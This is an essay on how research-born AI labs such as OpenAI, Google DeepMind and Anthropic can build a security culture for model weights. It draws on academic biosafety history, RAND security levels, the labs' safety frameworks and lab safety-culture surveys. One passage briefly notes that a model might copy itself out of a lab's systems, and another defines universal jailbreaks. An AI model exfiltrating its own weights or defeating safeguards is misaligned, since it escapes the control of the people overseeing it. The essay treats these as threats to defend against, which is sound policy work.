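# How research-born AI organizations acquire a security culture, with lessons from academic biosafety

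## Open research habits and what high security asks instead

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, took their founders, much of their early staff and many of their working habits from academic research. Academics publish what they find, share code, talk openly about unfinished work and let senior scientists run their own projects. These companies now hold model weights, the numbers that store what a trained AI model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which both criminals and governments have reason to want.

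A research-born AI lab can buy locks, monitoring software and a security department, but a security culture is harder to acquire. A security culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine how people protect things from deliberate theft or misuse, including when nobody is checking. The nearest precedent is academic biology. University laboratories that handle dangerous organisms began with much the same open research habits, and over fifty years they adopted review committees and containment rules and became subject to legal limits on who may hold certain pathogens.

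### What scientists think they owe each other

The classic account of these habits is Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four norms that scientists enforce on one another. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, regardless of who makes it or their nationality, religion or class, and keeping scientific careers open to anyone with the talent. "Communism" (the quotation marks are Merton's) means common ownership of findings. Disinterestedness depends more on institutions than on motives. Scientists may want fame or money, but their colleagues punish them for bending results to get it. Organized skepticism means suspending judgment until the evidence is in, even about beliefs that churches or states treat as settled.

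High security disturbs the norm of common ownership most. Merton reasoned that every finding builds on other people's earlier work, so the finder can claim only recognition for it. A law may carry its discoverer's name, but anyone may use it. Recognition comes only with publication, so scientists publish out of ambition as well as duty. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley admired him as a genius but thought him selfish and anti-social, even though Cavendish had no ulterior motive for his silence.

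Openness also has a practical use, because other scientists can build on a published result and find mistakes in it. Merton thought fraud was almost absent from science. He doubted that scientists were better people than anyone else, and instead credited the scrutiny of fellow experts, which he likened to rigorous policing. *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context* (2007) places his essay in a period of intense political activity in science, and stresses this picture of a profession that already polices itself. Scientists who answer to their peers see little need for an outside supervisor. Universities apply the same idea when they give wide freedom to the principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs a laboratory and raises its money.

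Merton inferred the norms from what scientists wrote and from what made them indignant. He did not count how often scientists followed them, and he described many strains on the norms, including quarrels over priority, patents that gave inventors the right to withhold knowledge, and the scientists of 1914 who put their nations first and disparaged the enemy's research. The essay is therefore better evidence of what scientists thought was right than of how they behaved. Merton held that scientists follow these norms because they believe them right as well as efficient. This belief can make a laboratory harder to secure, because a person trained that way may take an order to stop sharing as an order to behave badly.

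### How three AI labs came by these habits

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company, "strongly encouraged" its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and promised to share any patents with the world. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Pieter Abbeel advised it. According to Fortune (2015), the founders were uneasy about AI research that was published but followed commercial interests. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was still publishing most of its AI research, but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI has since restructured as a for-profit business. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to its mission statement across nine annual filings.

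DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and part of Google since 2014, recruited straight from universities. A former employee told Sifted, a European start-up news site, that the company "bought academia" and that its early premise was research without the need to make money. Its co-founder described a "hybrid culture" of academic thinking and start-up speed. Hassabis (2017), in *Our collaborations with academia to advance the field of AI*, counted more than 100 peer-reviewed papers and pointed to a research platform whose code DeepMind had just made public. Some of his staff also held university affiliations. DeepMind also supported senior researchers' autonomy outside the company by paying for academic laboratories to follow their own priorities "in whichever way they choose".

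A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. It included Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University. Members of the group had worked out scaling laws, which predict how AI models improve with size and data, and had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Anthropic departed early from the practice of publishing all research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company explains that it releases safety research but generally withholds work that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up the field.

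A company can publish less for reasons unrelated to preventing theft, and it can stop publishing while still letting most of its researchers open the same files. A fall in published papers is therefore weak evidence of better security.

### What changes under high security

High-assurance security is protection that testers or inspectors have shown to hold against a stated class of attacker. To reach it, a lab has to work against each of Merton's norms at some point. Need-to-know access limits staff to what their own work requires, which ends common ownership inside the lab. Two-person control requires a second authorized person to approve or be present for a sensitive action, so even a senior researcher cannot take one alone. Vetting takes into account personal facts, such as foreign ties, that scientists are supposed to ignore under the norm of universalism. Employers vet staff to guard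 against insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access, willingly or under pressure.

Secrecy also removes the outside scrutiny that Merton credited for the honesty of science. If only six people may see a result, nobody else can find the errors in it. A closed lab has to set up some other form of scrutiny among those with access, or accept that its research will get worse.

### Safety, security and culture

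In a laboratory, safety concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate acts, though outsiders often swap the two words. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) gives the official US definitions. Biosafety is the use of practices, training, equipment and specially designed buildings to protect workers, the community and the environment from accidental exposure to infectious agents and toxins, or their accidental release. Biosecurity is the protection and control of dangerous agents, and of critical information about them, against theft, misuse and intentional release. Staff at AI companies, however, mostly use "safety" to mean keeping a model's behavior from doing harm, so a lab can employ hundreds of people on safety in that sense and still guard its model weights poorly.

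Compliance means meeting written requirements, while culture also shapes how people behave between inspections. Stanford's biosafety guidance places safety culture within an organization's wider culture and uses the common description "the way we do things around here". A researcher might complete the annual security course, pass the quiz, and that weekend copy a model onto a personal machine to finish an experiment. The researcher's training record would still be perfect, but whether colleagues would find the copying normal or say something about it depends on the culture.

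Safety and security measures often support each other. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research institute GovAI, points out that tracking dangerous materials and limiting access to them reduce the risk of both accidents and theft. Training, physical containment and near-miss reporting mainly prevent accidents, but they also reveal people who work outside the rules.

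The conflict is over information. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed new biosafety rules in August 2026. Institutions already have to report significant accidents to the agency, and the public can obtain those reports through freedom-of-information requests. According to NIH's summary (2026), the draft would require each institution to post all its incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that never go to the agency.

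Publishing accident reports helps prevent accidents because a laboratory with the same centrifuge can learn from the failure before repeating it. If an AI lab discovers that a misconfigured server left its weights accessible to half the company, a full public report would help other labs check their own servers. But a thief could also learn from it which systems to try and how long the lab takes to notice a problem. The lab's safety officer and security officer would therefore give opposite advice about publishing the report, both with good reason.

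### How academic biology acquired its controls

American biosafety specialists first met in 1955, in classified sessions at Fort Detrick, a military site in Maryland. University representatives were attending by 1966. The subject became urgent for academics in the early 1970s, when Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed ways to combine DNA from different bacteria. Nobody knew what would happen if an altered organism escaped. In 1974 these three and other leading scientists called for a voluntary pause in such experiments, and in February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to work out safety principles. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar, which individual scientists organized, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that came into force a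 month later.

NIH turned the principles into guidelines in 1976 and made them binding on the research it paid for. Each funded institution had to set up an institutional biosafety committee to review the covered research. Resnik describes the current membership rule, which requires at least five people with suitable expertise, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* recounts how NIH later moved administration to the institutions, exempted some kinds of experiment and relaxed its requirements as scientists came to understand the risks better. The guidelines also shaped practice in private companies that they did not bind.

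By 1979 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had also established four biosafety levels, which match laboratory containment precautions to the danger of the organism and the work. Laboratories around the world use them. The examples below come from Resnik.

| Level | Agents | Example | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | *Escherichia coli* | Standard good practice, surfaces that are easy to clean |
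| BSL-2 | Moderate risk if a worker inhales, swallows or touches them | Influenza virus, HIV | Hand-washing sinks, eye-wash stations, equipment to decontaminate waste |
| BSL-3 | Can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infection | Tuberculosis | Work inside safety cabinets, controlled airflow, sealed windows |
| BSL-4 | High risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus | Isolated zone or separate building, air-supplied suits or safety cabinets, decontamination on leaving |

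All of this was about accidents. Congress added rules against theft some twenty years after the NIH guidelines. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues, 2022) describes how those rules developed. A 1996 law, prompted by worry about how easily people could obtain disease-causing organisms, ordered the government to list the most dangerous ones and control their transfer. The pathogens and toxins on that list are called select agents. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two senators and several journalists, killing five people and sickening 17. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then restricted who could have access to select agents, and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added safeguards and security measures. Today only registered laboratories and approved people may hold select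 agents.

In 2008 the Federal Bureau of Investigation named Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, as its suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks. He died by suicide before he could stand trial. If the bureau was right, the attacker was an insider whom the institute had trusted to work with anthrax.

Biosafety rules are still changing. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines, now nearly 50 years old, with a policy that covers all biohazards in biomedical laboratories. The policy would apply to any institution that takes NIH money, even for research that someone else funds. It would not apply to institutions that take none, and NIH asks how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. A separate new federal policy covers risky pathogen research. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw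 Mixed Reviews* (2026), some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will add to the confusion.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

Academic biology and AI research both employ people who are trained to publish and used to running their own work, and both give them dangerous material to work with. In both fields, practitioners wrote the first rules themselves while outsiders were growing alarmed. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose AI Safety Levels it "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels. That first version requires stricter precautions as a model's capabilities pass set thresholds.

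The virologist Angela Rasmussen complains that AI labs work under far looser rules than virologists, who answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international regulation. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells recent incidents at AI companies as if virologists had caused them. A novel virus leaks from "Lab 1" into a competitor's laboratory and another reaches Europe, and Lab 1 owns up only when the infected competitors are about to report it. An imagined bystander insists, more firmly each time, that these people should not regulate themselves.

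*Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 defense of the field, supports the description of virology by noting that two federal departments regulate the work and that local committees with community members manage laboratory safety. But both pieces come from a profession defending itself, and detailed rules do not guarantee careful laboratories. Resnik records that the SARS virus escaped twice from a laboratory in Beijing during the epidemic of 2003–2004, infecting nine people and killing one, and that NIH and CDC reported serious biosafety lapses of their own in 2014. Rasmussen's satire is also mainly about escapes, so its argument concerns safety. For theft, a fairer comparison is the select agent laws, which require biologists to get government approval merely to hold a listed organism.

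AI labs can learn only so much from pathogen security because model weights and pathogens are stolen in different ways. Inventory checks, a standard part of pathogen security, can reveal a missing vial, although they may miss a thief who takes a few drops of a culture and grows more. They would not detect copied weights, because the original stays where it was. The copy can also travel over a network to someone who has never entered the building.

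NIH can attach conditions to its grants, and universities need the grants. AI labs get their money from investors and customers, and no public funder has similar leverage over them. Competition between labs gives them a commercial motive to guard their model weights, but also a motive to skip any precaution that delays the next model. Few universities have a similar commercial motive to guard a stock of virus.

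Congress wrote the select agent laws mainly with terrorists in mind. AI labs must also expect foreign intelligence services, which can spend years on a single target and put pressure on employees or their families. The RAND security levels, a five-step scale for protecting model weights, rise with the strength of the attacker that the protection should stop, while biosafety levels depend on the danger of the organism and the work, regardless of who might want to steal the organism.

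## Deciding what to protect and against whom

A lab that guards everything equally will either leave its model weights too exposed or make ordinary research miserable. Before buying any protection, a lab's managers have to list what the lab holds and name the strongest attacker each item must withstand. A control that stops an amateur hacker may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service, and the choice of attacker largely determines how much inconvenience researchers will face. Naming the attacker also lets researchers question the decision, because few can dispute an instruction to "protect our secrets" but many can dispute a claim that a state agency would spend a year trying to steal a particular set of files.

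### RAND's attackers, routes and levels

AI companies take much of their vocabulary for this decision from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and excludes source code, training data, tampering with a model, and misuse of a model through the company's product.

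RAND chose weights partly because they combine everything expensive about a model, namely its data, algorithms and computing power. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture (the structure fixed before training), which the weights may reveal. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas such as the architecture, which many staff need to know and an engineer can memorize. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and most uses do not require anyone to read them directly. At a steady 10 megabits per second, copying two terabytes out of a building would take more than 18 days, while a one-megabyte file describing the architecture would take less than a second.

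The researchers collected 38 attack routes and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, abusing stolen credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are methods specific to AI (such as querying a model until the attacker can imitate it), less obvious ways into data or networks, physical break-ins, tampering with a supplier's hardware or software, and human intelligence, which includes bribing or threatening employees. A lab can use the catalog to find categories it has neglected, which matters because even excellent software security does little against an attacker who can bribe a technician.

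RAND listed a route if it found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. Without such evidence, it accepted a route if several experts testified that secret cases existed, or if most of the experts who commented considered the method new but likely. Experts then estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, and revised the estimates in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The published scores are rough averages of informed opinion, so a lab should not read them as measured success rates.

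Each of the five security levels answers one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack | Roughly what it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software updates, sensible passwords and permissions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Thorough use of standard industry practice |
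| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, a program against insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Weights isolated from other systems, hardened data centers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, new kinds of hardware, probably state help |

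The same foreign agency can appear in both of the last two rows. It is an SL4 attacker while the lab is one of its many targets, and an SL5 attacker once its government decides it must have the model. A lab therefore has to guess how badly a state will want its next model, which depends on what the model can do.

Companies also use the labels loosely. In a footnote to its safety framework, Google says it adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the concrete measures, and quotes RAND's warning that the measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company that writes "SL3" is naming an attacker it hopes to stop, and has not necessarily installed any particular control.

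Two things have changed since 2024. First, RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, but AI now does some of the work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Ten criminals with such a model might manage what once took a much larger group, so a lab that has planned for SL3 attackers needs to recheck its estimate. Second, the model itself may be the thief, by copying itself out of the lab's systems. Google lists protection against this among the benefits of security, but concedes that RAND did not design its levels for it.

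### What biologists do differently

Biologists grade the organism and the work separately. Under NIH's guidelines, a researcher starts from the organism's risk group, a number from 1 to 4 that reflects how seriously it can harm a healthy adult and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. The researcher then considers the procedure, including how much material it uses and whether any step creates an aerosol. The resulting biosafety level (BSL) can be higher or lower than the risk group's number. HIV is in risk group 3, yet laboratories handle patients' blood samples at BSL-2. Staff who grow research quantities of the virus typically add BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 room, and staff who produce large or concentrated volumes move to BSL-3.

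An AI lab could grade the risk of each activity involving model weights in the same way. Storing an encrypted backup that nobody opens carries little risk. Serving customers through an interface carries more, although the interface returns only text. A researcher who studies the model's inner workings may need to read the weights directly, and an engineer who copies them to a new data center exposes them to the staff there. A lab that assigns one security level to all of this work will overprotect the backup or underprotect the copying.

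AI companies could also copy the biosafety rule that a principal investigator who changes an approved experiment must take the change back to the institutional biosafety committee. A biologist who moves from a flask to a fermenter needs a new review even though the virus is the same. AI companies mostly reassess when the model improves. Google checks for a material change in capability after a run of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. Neither policy would require a new assessment if a company doubled the number of people with access to an unchanged model.

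One recent case comes closer to the biological practice. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for physical security at data centers and for the security of its computing platforms, because it was building more of its own data centers and running more servers directly. A lab could make such reviews automatic by listing the changes that require one, such as a new site, a new contractor with access, or a new tool that reads raw weights. Reviews should also be able to lower the level of protection, as they do when biologists switch to a weakened strain. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model's weights is pointless once the company has released them publicly.

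Biosafety levels don't account for thieves, so an AI lab has to do so itself. For each asset, it must consider what harm could follow if someone stole it, how staff handle it, and who would want it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical lab has 400 employees and one leading model, which it sells access to through an online interface. Its managers sort five assets by how much harm their theft would do. RAND designed its security levels for model weights, so for the other assets, a level here indicates only which attacker the protection should stop.

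| Asset | Harm if stolen | Who would want it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the newest model | The thief can run it at once, without safeguards | States, criminals | SL4 |
| Training code | A rival with enough computing power saves months of work | States, rival companies | SL3 to read, SL4 to change |
| Research ideas | A few methods give the lab its lead; most will be in papers within a year | Rival companies, states | SL3 for the few, SL2 for the rest |
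| Internal chat | Little from one message; the whole archive reveals plans, passwords and who has access | Anyone preparing a larger theft | SL2, with SL3 for some channels |
| Test sets | Developers can train on the answers, which ruins the test; some questions contain dangerous details | Rival companies, would-be weapon makers | SL2, with SL3 for hazardous sets |

The training code is the hardest case. The head of training wants SL2, because 150 engineers edit the code every day. The head of security points out that the code runs on machines that load the weights, so anyone who can change the code could make it copy the weights. They agree to let many people read the code, but to guard the ability to change it as strongly as the weights themselves. The same reasoning applies to any ordinary system that can reach a sensitive one, such as the software that installs updates.

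The lab has less control over research ideas. Restricting access to documents slows hackers, but an employee who leaves for a competitor can take an idea along without copying a file. The managers therefore reserve SL3 for a handful of methods. A longer list would hinder every researcher while protecting ideas that other labs will soon discover anyway.

Chat is hard to grade because its contents vary. If staff paste passwords and unpublished results into it, the archive needs the same protection as the most sensitive item in it. The lab can either protect all of it at SL3 or give staff a convenient alternative for sensitive material. It chooses the second option, which will work only if researchers use the alternative even when they are in a hurry.

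Six months later the lab trains its model further on a partner's unpublished virology data and rents servers in a second country. The table does not flag either change. A rule borrowed from biology would require the project's leader to request a review before making them. The reviewers might raise the level for the new weights, move some test questions into the hazardous set, and ask who employs the technicians at the rented site.

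AI labs do some of this sorting. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for several clearance levels, a data classification scheme, and internal barriers that depend on the type of asset. It listed training techniques among the sensitive material. But the labs' public commitments are mostly about model weights.

### What the three companies now promise

The current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in force since July 2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (published in April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). All three tie protection to what a model can do. The capabilities in the table match only roughly, because each company sets its own thresholds.

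| What the model can do | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited expertise make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | SL2+ | Security controls at the "High" threshold |
| Replace scarce experts in designing new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, covering more uses; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry | No separate level | Safeguards during development too, at the "Critical" threshold |
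| Give major help with cyberattacks | No threshold | SL2+ | Security controls at High; safeguards during development too at Critical |
| Greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research | Internal monitoring and security research projects; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry | SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for full automation | Security controls at High; safeguards during development too at Critical |

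ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards it first applied in 2025. Google's SL2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND assigns those attackers to SL3, so a reader who compares only the numbers could overrate or underrate Google's security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes, describes SL2+ as higher than the previous version's standard for misuse.

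OpenAI's framework is the hardest to compare. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, observes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical thresholds. The critic wanted the company to name the attackers it means to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching those thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company says Astra requires stronger safeguards, but as of early December it does not appear to have published the new framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate legal compliance document in May and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

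#### Attackers left out

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to protect model weights against non-state attackers. The only insiders the standard originally excluded were highly sophisticated employees under a state's control. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable for a model that is dangerous mainly when many people use it, but weaker for one that can automate AI research, where a single well-funded thief would be enough. For that capability, Anthropic recommends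 that the industry guard against malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold includes monitoring staff for signs of trouble, but the company does not promise to stop such insiders.

Google's reasons are brief and easier to dispute. It accepts SL2+ for models that help with weapons because, it argues, the people who would gain most from them have limited resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing them as a criminal syndicate. But the thief and the user can be different people. A syndicate could sell the weights, and a careless or angry insider could post them online. By the time RAND wrote in 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

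Google concedes that states might want a model with cyberattack skills. But it argues that automated defenses and social adaptation would limit the damage, so the benefit of higher security probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation. Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The first exception could keep standards low across the industry, since each company could justify weak security by citing the others.

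#### Promises narrowed or delayed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original version as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for everyone, and SL4 appears only among the recommendations. The company now promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures, though it may still pause at other times. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks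 to work on protections.

Anthropic now sets most of its security goals in a public roadmap, and says it will grade itself against them but does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal was a small-scale trial of research under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the first phase, an inventory of components with estimates of cost and time, was due on May 15, 2026. Ten days before the deadline, the company moved it to September 30 to free staff for more urgent hardening of its existing systems. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal. Its engineers had built prototype environments to find out how much extreme security would reduce productivity, but had given the physical controls little attention.

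Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its list of hardening improvements by July 1, 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but its examples do not include the hardening work. On these dates, the capability it worries about most could arrive several months before most of the hardening is finished.

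### The dispute over SL5

None of the three companies names SL5 as its target for any capability. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success at AI safety would involve, argues that they should. The commenter thinks that once AI systems make total AI research more than five times as productive, it is crucial to secure them against states with very large resources, which requires at least SL5.

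Google describes much the same danger but recommends security one level lower, at SL4. It warns that a thief with enough computing power could use a model that automates AI research to reach far greater capabilities in a short time, possibly with catastrophic results. But SL4 is meant to protect against a state's routine operations, and a government that believed Google's warning would be unlikely to treat the theft as routine. Google's reasoning therefore supports SL5 better than SL4.

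The main objection to SL5 is that no company can achieve it. RAND judged it out of reach in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security community. One difficulty is that customers expect to use the model online at any hour, which limits how far a company can isolate it. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. Its October report was more hopeful, and it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. AI companies have a reason to stress the difficulty of SL5 because they would bear its cost. RAND's similar view gives theirs some independent support, though many of RAND's interviewees worked at AI companies.

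State help would make stronger security feasible. Intelligence agencies know how other states break into networks and could test a lab's defenses with the same methods, as well as help vet staff. A government that gave this help would probably want some control over whom the lab hires and what it publishes. Researchers from academia may resist that control more than the security itself.

Another objection is that SL5 at one company would achieve little. Google argues that its recommended levels will work only if the whole field applies them. Anthropic fears that a developer that pauses to build defenses will fall behind while the least careful developers set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that if the industry recommendations describe what it takes to keep people safe, a company plan that falls short of them is inadequate.

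A company's security matters more when it has a larger lead over its competitors. If three labs hold equally capable models, a spy agency will steal from the least secure one, so the best-defended lab's security mostly protects its own commercial interests. If one lab is a year ahead, a spy agency can gain that year only by stealing that lab's weights, and weak security at other labs doesn't expose them. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits this reasoning. However, a company can easily misjudge its lead, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that its rivals are close behind.

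Agreements could also reduce the number of attackers. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. That would spare a lab some of the cost of SL5 if the states most able to steal the weights had joined the regime and kept to it.

A lab that cannot settle the dispute can still separate the slow work from the rest. It can update passwords and permissions in weeks, but an isolated data center takes years to plan and build, so a lab that waits for proof that a state wants its model will have started too late. Anthropic used a prototype to examine the systems that would take longest to change, which takes relatively few resources and helps a lab find out where to begin.

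## Measuring the culture an organization already has

The hypothetical lab with 400 employees has graded its assets and identified who might attack it. Its managers still do not know whether staff paste passwords into chat, lend one another access or keep restricted files on their own laptops. If they write new rules before finding out, they may target habits staff don't have and overlook common ones. They will also have no baseline for judging later whether anything improved.

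University laboratories have measured their safety culture for more than a decade, mostly by questionnaire. The questionnaires cover accidents much more than theft, which affects what an AI lab can borrow from them. Investigators can compare researchers' belief that their laboratory is safe with their injuries, because a researcher who burns a hand knows it. An AI lab can't check its staff's confidence in its security the same way, because it may never learn that someone copied its model weights.

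### What senior and junior scientists see

In December 2008 a chemical fire at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) fatally burned Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant. In 2011 the university founded a Center for Laboratory Safety, which commissioned the first international survey of researchers' safety attitudes and practices. Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, a seller of safety-compliance software, helped launch the survey. About 2,400 scientists responded, mostly in the United States and Britain. According to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, 86% thought their laboratories were safe places to work, though just under half had suffered an injury.

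Those two figures can both be true, because most of the injuries were cuts and needle pricks. Answers to narrower questions are harder to reconcile with the 86%. Only 60% had received training on the specific hazards they worked with, and 30% had witnessed an injury that needed medical attention. More than a quarter of junior researchers had hurt themselves without telling their supervisor. One respondent, scratched by a monkey, wrote that it was "bound to happen". People who think this way can call a laboratory safe if it has only the usual accidents.

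The survey also found large gaps between ranks. In widely cited figures reported by EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, 94% of senior researchers thought appropriate safety measures were in place, compared with 69% of junior researchers. The University of Maryland asked principal investigators and the researchers who work for them matching questions in its *Research Safety Survey*, which it ran after setting out its safety expectations in 2014.

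| Survey | Statement | Senior staff who agreed | Junior staff who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | Appropriate safety measures are in place | 94% | 69% |
| International | Safety takes precedence over all other lab priorities | 36% | 12% |
| International | People work alone in the lab every day | 26% | 40% |
| Maryland | The principal investigator has set clear rules for working alone | 81% | 50% |
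| Maryland | The principal investigator gives feedback on safety | 75% | 45% |
| Maryland | The principal investigator enforces the lab's safety rules | 91% | 69% |
| Maryland | Lab members can report unsafe conditions without fear of reprisal | 96% | 87% |

Junior researchers see more of the daily work than senior staff do. Half of Maryland's principal investigators spent less than two hours a day in the laboratory, while 58% of the researchers spent six or more. Senior staff were also judging their own conduct when they said whether they enforced the rules. But junior staff can be wrong too. A new engineer at an AI lab may say that nobody checks file transfers because she doesn't see the monitoring software that does. Her answer is still useful, since she will act on what she believes.

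An AI lab whose leaders assess their own culture should therefore expect too favorable a result, especially about daily practice. If only senior researchers had answered the international survey, its organizers would have reported that 94% were satisfied. Some biologists still survey only leaders. *State of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories*, published in February 2026, surveyed the directors of laboratories that test for mad cow disease and related brain diseases. Most of the 25 questions asked whether a given procedure was in place. Directors can answer that well, but they are poorly placed to know whether technicians follow the procedure after hours.

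Junior staff can also describe their own supervisor. *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015) reports a later UCLA analysis of the survey's American answers. Among junior academics whose principal investigator did not actively support safety, 72% had witnessed or suffered three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose principal investigator actively checked that people worked safely. The lead author cautioned that the link is not necessarily causal. Each respondent supplied both answers, and someone who has seen several bad accidents may judge their supervisor more harshly. The result still gives an AI lab good reason to compare research teams as well as ranks.

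### Scales and self-assessments

Researchers who want to score culture usually measure safety climate, the views of safety that staff share at a given moment. Mareedu (2021), in *Development and validation of biosafety climate scale*, built a scale for biological laboratories at American public universities. The project used surveys, interviews and program evaluation to study perceptions, practices and the measures in place. A national survey then compared the views of researchers and biosafety professionals.

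Mareedu validated the scale with two statistical methods. Exploratory factor analysis identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, such as questions about supervisors. Confirmatory factor analysis tests how well a proposed grouping fits the answers. Together they can show that a set of questions measures something coherent, but showing that laboratories with high scores have fewer infections would require accident records.

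Other teams have built general scales for universities. *Safety climate in university laboratories. Part I* used responses from 993 people and proposed reducing the answers to a single number. *A multi-site pilot test study to measure safety climate* reported an average score of 3.92 out of 5 from 971 people at five American universities. An average is less useful for security than for accident prevention, because a thief needs only one careless team. A lab with nine careful teams and one careless team could easily score 3.92.

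The most useful model for an AI lab is a self-assessment framework that covers theft as well as accidents. An international working group on biosafety and biosecurity culture issued it as a working draft in January 2020, adapting it from the way the nuclear industry assesses its safety and security culture. The group included American agencies, the World Health Organization, universities and companies. The framework's questionnaire has 20 statements on each of four subjects: management systems, the behavior of leaders and staff, guiding principles, and beliefs. Several would need little change at an AI lab, including those on whether the organization has a program against insider threats, whether following an authorized colleague through a restricted door is ever acceptable, and whether the respondent would report a coworker's unusual behavior.

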